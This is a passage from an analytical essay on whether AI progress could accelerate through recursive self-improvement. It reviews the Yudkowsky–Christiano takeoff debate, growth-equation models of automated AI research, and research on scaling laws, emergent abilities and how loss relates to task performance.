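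Another commenter in the thread takes scaling laws seriously but disputes that they imply a slow takeoff. The commenter argues that compute and data dominate while the details of an architecture mostly don't matter, so the laws must come mainly from the distribution of the data. If so, a slow, smooth curve for text needn't carry over to other domains or to longer tasks. Kaplan and colleagues found that the exponent barely changed between web text, books and Wikipedia, which is some evidence that the laws carry over, but only from one kind of text to another. Returns in a new domain could also be worse than in text.

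It is also hard to reconcile with the first argument. If architecture hardly matters, a self-improving system has little to gain from redesigning its own network and would have to find or generate better data instead. The commenter partly avoids this problem by limiting the claim to architecture "in the narrow sense", and thinks bigger design changes probably do matter.

### The threshold between chimpanzees and humans

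Another case for abrupt gains doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. Its best-known defenders are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger explain how it relates to the older argument from recursive self-improvement. They recall that around 2008 most people either ignored advanced AI, doubted that it could go far beyond human ability, or expected growth to continue as usual. The older argument replied to these views that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly improve until it left people far behind.

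Soares and Bensinger still consider that argument correct, but deep learning changed their view of the order of events, because people might stumble on an artificial general intelligence "that can do crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement". One commenter on their post disputes the history, pointing out that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, intended to build a self-improving "seed AI". A defender of the post replies to another critic that the important moment is when an AI either becomes able to improve itself or crosses the kind of threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, whichever comes first. The defender concedes that Yudkowsky and others may have confused the two.

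That concession changes what the sceptics would need to show. Even a proof that k stays below 1 would leave room for a leap in ability from another source. Such a leap wouldn't by itself be recursive self-improvement, but it would matter here if it produced systems so much better at research that k rose above 1.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky sets out the evolutionary evidence. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans. Yet those brains were general enough to design nuclear plants. He infers that a small change to a mind suited to chimpanzee problems can produce one that can handle a far wider range of problems. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment.

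The neuron counts in Astral Codex Ten make the example more comparable to scaling laws. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly four times as many neurons, yet only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. A smooth measure of brain size would not have set the second step apart. The timing is also suggestive, though Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced. The seven million years from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans are about 1.4 per cent of the time since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 per cent of AI's history up to 2021 is about a year.

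Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements could go unused until they happened to help with survival, and evolution then picked them up quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with excellent products and no sales department, whose revenue soars when someone sets one up. AI companies, by contrast, look for usefulness all the time and should find the easy improvements as they go. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in this reply. One is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture, which raises the question of whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at it. The other is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes AI more capable.

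The reply considerably weakens the analogy, but it is less reassuring about pretraining than it might seem. Christiano grants that evolution produced smooth change only on the measure it was optimising, and that other traits could change very fast. Pretraining optimises next-token loss, so his reasoning supports smooth progress in loss, but in research ability only to the extent that developers measure that ability and train for it.

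Yudkowsky also concedes that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training, follows a relatively more gradual path than evolution did, at least for large stacks of Transformers, which learn a huge number of shallow patterns across many domains. But he thinks researchers could still come across a deeper kind of generality. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further and expects the danger to come from a future paradigm quite unlike language models. It estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in that paradigm might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, while the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. On the lower estimate, takeoff would probably be very sharp even without recursive self-improvement. But this view is compatible with nearly everything the sceptics claim about language models.

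### What would count as evidence against a threshold

If no existing measurement would show a threshold coming, a long record of smooth progress can't count against it, and the sceptic may reasonably ask what evidence would. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers one way to make the question precise. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the extrapolated trend, and measures its size by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. In the invented example above, the best system reaches 4 in year 10.5 and the old curve would reach it in year 15, so the discontinuity is about four and a half years. An observer who tracked only the best system would discover it after it had begun.

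AI Impacts found no argument that convincingly raised the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate" for technology in general, though it considers the question open. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument by analogy. A traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, with three cliffs along the way, would still need positive evidence to believe that the biggest cliff yet was a mile ahead. These arguments put the burden of proof on people who predict a threshold, which seems right, but they don't rule one out. The base rate also depends on which measures people choose to count.

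Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't agree on what to measure. Commenting on Astral Codex Ten's summary of their debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from a score on that test which abilities came with it. Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trends a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth line and then expect smoothness from abilities that have no known relation to it. Christiano said he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, spending or any current benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. That request is fair, because if a forecaster rejects every available measure and can't suggest a better one, nobody can check the prediction before it comes true.

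Yudkowsky did commit himself on some points. Christiano expects world output to double within a four-year period, which takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky said that this would not happen, so a four-year doubling that came first would count against him. In a later conversation with Christiano, he cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, in an area where DeepMind had already put in substantial effort. If the report was true, he wrote, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Christiano could respond as he does to past jumps such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by saying that too few people were working on the problem to make the smaller advances in between, but that explanation gets weaker as investment grows.

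Yudkowsky and Christiano also estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16 per cent and Christiano at less than 4 per cent. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system with a gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had thought it at least four times as likely as Christiano had, but it is weak evidence about thresholds. Christiano had already allowed that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, and fast progress in mathematics doesn't need a sudden leap in generality.

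It is harder to tell what would count as evidence against Soares and Bensinger's view. They invite critics to ask for predictions in advance, but they also count AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that far surpassed people at board games, as a vindication of the argument from recursive self-improvement, even though AlphaZero didn't redesign itself. If AI that overtakes people confirms the argument with or without recursive self-improvement, then only AI that stays near human level could count against it. That would test whether machines can far exceed people, which Soares and Bensinger say the argument was meant to show, but it wouldn't test whether progress accelerates.

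The forum commenter's forecast that progress will jump after AI research becomes autonomous is the easiest of these to check. It would look doubtful if AI systems did research without human help, their owners let them work on their successors, and progress still hadn't sped up a year or two later.

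## The view that a scaling law is one term in the feedback loop

Yudkowsky and many of his critics agree that AI has a critical point, but disagree about where language models stand relative to it. Christiano (2018) doubts that any single point matters so much. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. He argues that even this version would bring almost the same rate of growth and almost the same military capabilities as very powerful AI.

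Christiano addressed recursive self-improvement in a reply to Soares and Bensinger. In the view he attributes to them, early AI systems improve some parts of their own design and then stall, because people designed the rest. Later, a single innovation pushes k above 1 and sets off runaway progress in a world that still looks much like today's. Christiano expects k to pass 1 well before takeoff, without dramatic effects at first, because AI will still be improving slowly compared with human abilities.

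This is possible because k leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. To forecast takeoff, Christiano would start from the speed at which human researchers have been improving AI, then extend the trend with a growth model. He thinks this method gives a reasonable probability of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within one year before it has doubled within four. Astral Codex Ten puts Christiano's estimate at about one in three. He thinks it very unlikely that a takeoff will last only weeks or that a small team will bring one about.

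He also expects that by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other kinds of work, with a median guess of about a trillion. If research at an AI company doubled in speed while AI was still of little use elsewhere, that would be evidence against his view.

Continuous progress can still be fast. Using a growth model of this kind, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

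Anyone who extends a trend faces Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil, that a trend set by human researchers is weak evidence of what happens when AI replaces them. A growth model can meet this objection by specifying how AI contributes to the research, which also shows where the scaling law fits in the model.

### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

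dA/dt = R^q · A^(1−b)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent q measures the returns to parallel effort. If q is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If q is one-half, doubling yearly progress takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond.

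Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which determines the doubling time:

(dA/dt)/A = R^q / A^b

With b above zero and research effort constant, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Efficiency grows linearly with time if b is 1, and roughly as the square of time if b is one-half.

If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, with A^b growing at the same rate as R^q. Each doubling of research effort then brings q/b doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. The same calculation gives an r of about 5 for the semiconductor industry.

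Cunningham and colleagues point out that r can be found without knowing q and b separately. When progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both of which are observable in principle. But a high r doesn't make progress accelerate while people do all the research, because a feedback loop requires R to depend on A, and better chips or algorithms don't produce more people.

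### Where the scaling law enters

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams in which arrows connect the quantities that affect each other. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in the other. They multiply the elasticities along a route through the diagram to find its strength, then add the strengths of the routes to find the total feedback.

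In their baseline model, two routes lead from efficiency back to new improvements in efficiency. The first is direct, since past discoveries make later ones harder or easier to find. In the equation above, its elasticity is 1 − b. The second passes through the capability of the AI systems, because better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then does more research. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

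(1 − b) + (elasticity of capability to efficiency) × (elasticity of new improvements to capability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. If a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than one per cent, the growth rate goes up, and the next one per cent rise takes less time.

A scaling law describes how capability, measured as loss, responds to training compute. If a better algorithm acts exactly like extra compute, the law also gives the elasticity of capability to efficiency, but no other term in the condition. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the best-measured link in the loop. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, write that the most uncertain link is the one from capability to the rate of algorithmic progress. The condition multiplies the strengths of these links, so an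 argument from scaling laws alone leaves out the least certain factor.

The size of the scaling exponent also means little by itself, because it depends on the unit used for capability. With excess loss as the measure, the corrected Chinchilla constants give an elasticity of about 0.18, ignoring the sign. Cunningham and colleagues get about 6.5 with the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Neither number is more correct, because a unit that makes capability rise ten times as steeply with efficiency also makes research rise a tenth as steeply with capability, and the product stays the same. As long as both links use the same unit, the condition doesn't depend on whether returns to compute are "really" linear or logarithmic, the dispute that made the chess evidence so hard to interpret.

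Better algorithms may not act like extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T increases. In such a world, the scaling law for compute could look excellent even though algorithmic research on fixed hardware soon became useless. They cite evidence that past algorithmic gains have been larger at large scale, which gives this possibility some support. However, that pattern could also have arisen because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would suit it.

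### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, and one of its numbers, m, is invented because nobody has measured it. Suppose that excess loss falls as A^−a, and that research effort rises as excess loss to the power −m. A large m means that a small fall in loss brings a large gain in research. Putting the two together, research effort rises as A^(a·m), and the growth rate R^q/A^b becomes proportional to

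A^(q·a·m − b)

Progress accelerates when q·a·m exceeds b. If q equals b, then a·m must exceed 1. With the original Chinchilla exponents, a is about 0.15, so m must exceed about 6.5. With the corrected exponents, a is about 0.18, and m only has to exceed about 5.6.

The bar means that, for the loop to keep its pace when q equals b, a model with half the excess loss has to provide 49 times the research effort. Halving the excess loss requires the same 49-fold gain in efficiency. The table shows three values of m, with q and b both set to 1.

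| m | Gain in research effort from halving the excess loss | Time each doubling of efficiency takes, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 1.38 |
| 5.6 | 49 times | 1.00 |
| 8 | 256 times | 0.74 |

A small scaling exponent thus raises the threshold that m must exceed, but it doesn't settle whether AI can reach that threshold. If a were one-half, m would only have to exceed 2. The difficulty of the research matters just as much. With a unchanged, an r of 2 would halve the threshold to 2.8, and an r of one-half would double it to 11. Anyone who infers a slowing regime from the small exponent is implicitly assuming that m or r is low.

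A 49-fold gain seems large for a fall in total loss that would be only about 0.08 nats in Chinchilla's case. But m needn't be the same at every level of ability. A model too weak to finish any research task adds almost nothing, and the same may be true of a slightly better one. Around the point where models start to finish such tasks, the same fall in loss could make a very large difference.

The share of research that AI does also matters. Suppose human and AI effort add up, and m is 20 for AI effort alone. When AI does 10 per cent of the research, a small improvement raises total effort by only a tenth of the percentage by which it raises AI effort, so the effective m is 2. When AI does 28 per cent, the effective m is 5.6. The feedback can therefore grow stronger as automation spreads, even if the scaling exponent stays the same.

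This helps to reconcile Christiano's view with the existence of a threshold. The critical value is a total elasticity of 1, but going slightly past it changes very little. At 1.05, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so if the first took a year, the eleventh would still take more than eight months. A sudden takeoff requires the elasticity to rise quickly to well above 1. The equation doesn't determine whether it will, and Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about that.

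### Loops that weaken and loops that run through money

The elasticities can also fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and they show how this leads to growth spurts. If training consisted of two processes that each used half the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, doubling the efficiency of that process would cut total compute by a quarter. Making it infinitely efficient would cut total compute by half, so overall efficiency could never more than double. A loop based on that process might accelerate for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other one.

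A process may also be close to its natural limit. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already use 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity, research can improve them at most twofold. For reasons like these, an early acceleration would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities didn't, perhaps because the data needed to train them was scarce. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. This would be a problem for Christiano's test, since research could speed up greatly before AI was worth much elsewhere. But they add that a narrow system might discover methods that quickly broadened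 its own abilities.

Another feedback loop runs through revenue: a more capable model earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which are used to train a still more capable model. The scaling law is part of this loop too, in its original role as the link from compute to capability. The first sceptical argument from scaling laws, that the capability gained in one step doesn't bring in enough compute for the next, amounts to the claim that this loop has a strength below 1.

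Even if that claim is true, the system could still accelerate, because the loops add up. In the version with economic feedback, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three terms that must sum to more than 1: the research loop, the loop from revenue to training compute and data, and the loop from revenue to research compute. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 and a training-compute loop of 0.5 would each fade alone, but together they would pass the threshold. This would not be self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, which holds physical compute fixed, and it would probably be slower, since companies have to raise money and build data centres. But a sceptic who considers the loops one at a time may wrongly conclude that AI progress won't accelerate.

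### More researchers on the same chips

Better algorithms can also increase research effort without making any model more capable. If a model of the same ability needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. For example, because Chinchilla's network is smaller than Gopher's, a company could run roughly four copies of Chinchilla with the compute needed for one copy of Gopher.

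Suppose that AI does all of the research, that the hardware is fixed, and that A now measures how efficiently a model of a given ability runs. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, and so is R in the growth equation. This makes the growth rate proportional to A^(q−b), so progress accelerates when q exceeds b, that is, when r = q/b exceeds 1.

Neither a nor m appears in this condition. Once AI systems can do the research, progress could therefore accelerate by this route even if the scaling curve were completely flat and the models' loss stayed the same.

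In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use r in this way. They calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says this is really a model of a "labour explosion", since the AI systems increase in number but not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence whenever that was more productive.

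It is a lower bound only if the assumptions hold. AI has to do all the research, so the models must already be capable enough, and the scaling law may well affect whether they become so. Also, training a model with less compute doesn't always reduce the compute needed to run it. A better optimiser might reach the same loss with half the training compute but leave the network the same size, so running it would take just as much compute as before. Estimates of r based on training efficiency could therefore overstate how fast the AI workforce would grow.

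### When research tasks are complements

Counting copies also assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers were just units of effort, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and models research as a large set of tasks instead of a single quantity of effort.

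In his model, AI can do a share s of the tasks, called its capability, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can handle, so doing such a task better counts as a gain in efficiency. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the scarcest task determines the overall pace, and the shortage matters less as σ approaches 1.

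For σ of one-half, his formula for total research output becomes

R = 1 / (s²/X + (1 − s)²/L)

where L is the number of human researchers and X is the work that the AI systems can supply, counted in human researchers. It holds until AI work is spread so thinly that people do better to return to some of the automated tasks. From then on, output is simply L + X. The table gives the results of this formula, with the output of the human researchers alone set to 1.

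| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work equal to 10 times the human workforce | AI work equal to 1,000 times the human workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |

In the first row, a hundred times as much AI work adds hardly anything to output, because people still do half the tasks. In the first column of results, raising the share of tasks done by AI from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same amount of AI work has to cover more tasks. Output grows without limit only when both the amount of AI work and the share of tasks it covers increase.

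Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Let the work that a unit of compute can do rise as A^η, where A now stands for the general level of AI technology, and let the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as A^−μ. With L and the physical compute fixed, acceleration lasts only if

q·η > b and q·μ > (1 − σ)·b

The first condition requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. If A measures running efficiency directly, η is 1, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. The second condition requires the human share to shrink fast enough that people don't become the limit. Both conditions must hold, whereas the effects of the loops through revenue add together, so a strong loop can make up for a weak one.

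The scaling law therefore regains some of the importance it lost in the model of AI copies. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of excess loss. With σ at one-half, q equal to b and the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the excess loss would have to leave people with less than a seventh of the tasks they had before. If the loss curve is too shallow for this to happen, the loop fails even if copies become cheaper. A sceptic who accepts that r is above 1 could therefore still use the scaling exponent to argue that the second condition isn't met, but would need evidence on how the share of tasks left to people changes with loss.

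In Tadepalli's own calibration, by contrast, efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit, though his ranges are wide enough that either condition could fail. His model leaves out the compute that experiments use, and it assumes that people always keep some tasks, however few. If AI took over every task, only the first condition would remain, which is why the last few per cent of automation matter so much. Some forecasters also expect an explosion driven by AI that is far better than any person at choosing research directions. The model can represent that ability only as greater efficiency at the task, which is equivalent to a larger workforce.

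### The time each cycle takes

All of these equations treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement starts helping with the next as soon as it appears. Under this assumption, efficiency in the accelerating regime reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord objects that real feedback comes in cycles, because researchers have to find an improvement, train a system with it and deploy that system before it can help with the next improvement. Training runs alone can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

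Suppose the level starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. In discrete cycles, the level goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion, which would take a year and a half at three months a cycle. The level eventually passes every exponential, but it is finite after any number of cycles because a finite number of finite steps can't reach infinity.

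Ord proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the lengths of infinitely many cycles add up to a finite total and their gains add up to an infinite one. Cycles of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years, so even a gain of one unit per cycle would add up to infinity by then. The doublings in Yudkowsky's reply to Kurzweil follow this pattern. Cycles of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so no gain per cycle, however large, would make growth infinite in finite time.

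The result counts against an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define the term, though Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite capability in the real world. It doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, as the example with three-month cycles shows. If a laboratory's systems improved ten-trillion-fold in 18 months, the improvement would be finite but still a cause for concern.

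When cycle time stops falling, growth stops accelerating, provided each cycle multiplies efficiency by the same factor. Suppose every cycle doubles efficiency, and AI cuts the cycle from a year to a month. Growth speeds up from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year, then stays at that rate once the cycle can't get any shorter. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate from an exponential at human speed to an exponential at machine speed, and that efficiency would eventually approach a ceiling. This sequence depends on his assumption that the factor is constant. If the factor grew from cycle to cycle, growth would keep accelerating even at a fixed cycle time.

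On fixed hardware, a laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues mention that a laboratory could avoid long training runs by continuing to improve one model through further training instead of starting again. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research. Ord thinks the fastest loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

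This also limits what a forecaster can learn from trends. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would show that progress was accelerating. But Ord notes that efficiency would still be finite at every date even if that pattern continued for ever, and no finite record of returns can show whether efficiency will become infinite by some date.

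## Whether lower loss means greater ability to do AI research

The worked example of the growth model used an invented number, m, for how strongly research effort responds to a fall in excess loss. This number combines how much lower loss improves models' performance on tasks with how much that improvement speeds up research. Many researchers have studied how loss relates to task performance, mostly with short test questions, but there is much less evidence on how task performance relates to research output.

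### Emergent abilities

In 2022, the usual view was that scale brought sudden gains nobody could forecast. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For instance, GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until its training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

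A language model's failure at a task doesn't show that larger models will fail too. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

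Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six emergent tasks. Even among small models whose scores hadn't moved, the loss fell as models got larger, which suggested that they were making progress the scores didn't show.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If loss falls smoothly with scale, a model's probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly too. But if a correct answer has n tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is about p^n, which stays near zero over a wide range of scales and then climbs quickly. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and his coauthors acknowledge isn't true.

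Their tests supported the explanation. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the strict measure. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

That explains much of the early evidence, but not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 12 sets of questions repeatedly during training. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models scored no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. The exam questions showed the same threshold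 on a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The 2.2 threshold applies to the paper's own mixture of English and Chinese text, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97.

For AI research, it may not matter much whether a jump in measured ability comes from the scoring method. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and a training program with one serious bug may be useless. When the value of the work is all or nothing, a jump in a strict score is a real jump in usefulness, even if the network changed gradually.

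### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.98 finishes the task 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, of the time. Raising p to 0.99 lowers the loss on each step, −ln p, by only about 0.01 nats, but the model then finishes about 37 per cent of the time.

| Success on each step | Loss on each step, in nats | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps at which success is 50% |
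|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 13% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 90% | 693 |

The third column supports people who expect sudden gains, but the last column supports them less. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of task that the model can finish half the time. If errors fell in proportion to excess loss, that doubling would take about 49 times the compute. Compounding can therefore make a small fall in loss produce a large change on a task of a given length, but it doesn't turn diminishing returns into increasing ones.

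Real mistakes aren't independent, and many aren't fatal. A model that caught and repaired half of its mistakes would move from the first row of the table to the second with no change in its loss. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, 2026) compares text generation to a chaotic system, in which a small error at each step can lead far off course. It conjectures that there is a critical loss at which a model stays coherent long enough to learn to check and correct itself. If so, the relationship between loss and performance on long tasks would change at that point, but the conjecture is untested.

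### What an average leaves out

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with research. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and that a new model gives the correct token in those cases a probability of 90 per cent, up from 1 per cent in the old model. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045 nats. That is about 3 per cent of Chinchilla's remaining excess loss, and slightly better predictions of punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount.

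As compute increases, loss falls at different rates on different kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three collections of text and tracked the loss on separate subjects. With one collection, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions, and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. Differences between subjects generally shrank with scale, but some differences between varieties of English grew. Relative to American English, the models fell further behind on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English and caught up on Canadian English.

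The largest of these runs used 10^20 operations, several thousand times fewer than Chinchilla, so the exact rates may not hold for large models. Even so, predictions of the text most relevant to AI research may not improve at the average rate. One group of questions in the study is labelled "self-improvement", and the models' scores on it rise with compute. These scores measure how much probability a model gives to answers that fit the behaviour, not whether the model can improve anything.

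Task scores are even more irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related error rates to loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to forecast. Models may still have improved on some of these tasks, because the 39 per cent includes only tasks that fit one simple kind of curve.

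The results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve at a reading-comprehension task sooner than models trained on another. When they measured loss on computer code, the second group seemed to improve sooner.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Held and colleagues found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scale explained 28 per cent of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter. It explained 61 per cent when the researchers scored the letter and the full text of the answer together, with almost no reduction in accuracy.

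The best evidence for predictable scores comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and left loss out of the calculation altogether. On 12 benchmarks, accuracy Q followed

−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. Forecasts for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute were wrong by about two percentage points on average.

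Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation leads to a law of the same shape. If the score Q is p^n, then −ln Q is n times the loss per token, so a power law for the loss gives a power law for −ln Q. Such a law can produce what looks like a jump. Suppose −ln Q starts at 7 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy then rises from 0.1 per cent to 3, 17, 42 and 65 per cent. Someone who saw only the first two scores on an ordinary chart might not expect the next two, although all five follow the same law.

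Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method works well once a model has begun to do a task, but it can't reliably show when an ability that no model yet has will appear, which limits its use for forecasting research ability. The researchers also used only their own architecture and data, and about 20 training tokens per parameter for the main law.

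### Loss across different recipes

In experiments by Du and colleagues, models trained with the same text, tokeniser and architecture performed about equally well when they had the same loss, whatever their size and amount of training. This is good evidence for using loss as a guide to ability among such models, but using it to compare models that differ in text, tokeniser or architecture is much harder.

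*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. The models' ranking by loss on ordinary web text had an average correlation of 0.36 with their ranking by test score, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The paper also measured how well each model predicted solutions written by stronger models. Combining 80 statistics of this kind gave a correlation of 0.81.

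Loss was at a disadvantage here because the models had gone through different kinds of further training after pretraining, which can improve reasoning without making a model better at predicting web pages. The combined measure also had the advantage of using the models' scores on other tests. But a self-improving system would cause the same problem, since it would keep changing the architecture, the data and the later training. Those changes could make a model better at research while leaving its loss on web text unchanged, or lower the loss without improving its research ability.

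More detailed information about loss helps somewhat to predict accuracy. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the early part of its training run. The network used the language model's past scores and its probabilities for 256,000 separate tokens, and its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The standard curves that convert average loss into accuracy were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

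About 90 per cent of that improvement came from using past scores and a more flexible predictive model, without any information about loss. The other 10 per cent came from the separate token probabilities. Average loss did not improve predictions based on past scores. Averaging therefore discards useful information, but similar models' past scores on a task help most in predicting how well a model will do it. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, which are very different from open-ended research.

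### Irreducible loss as a ceiling

Another argument for a limit is that loss can't fall below E, the irreducible loss, so a model's ability would stop improving once its loss reached E.

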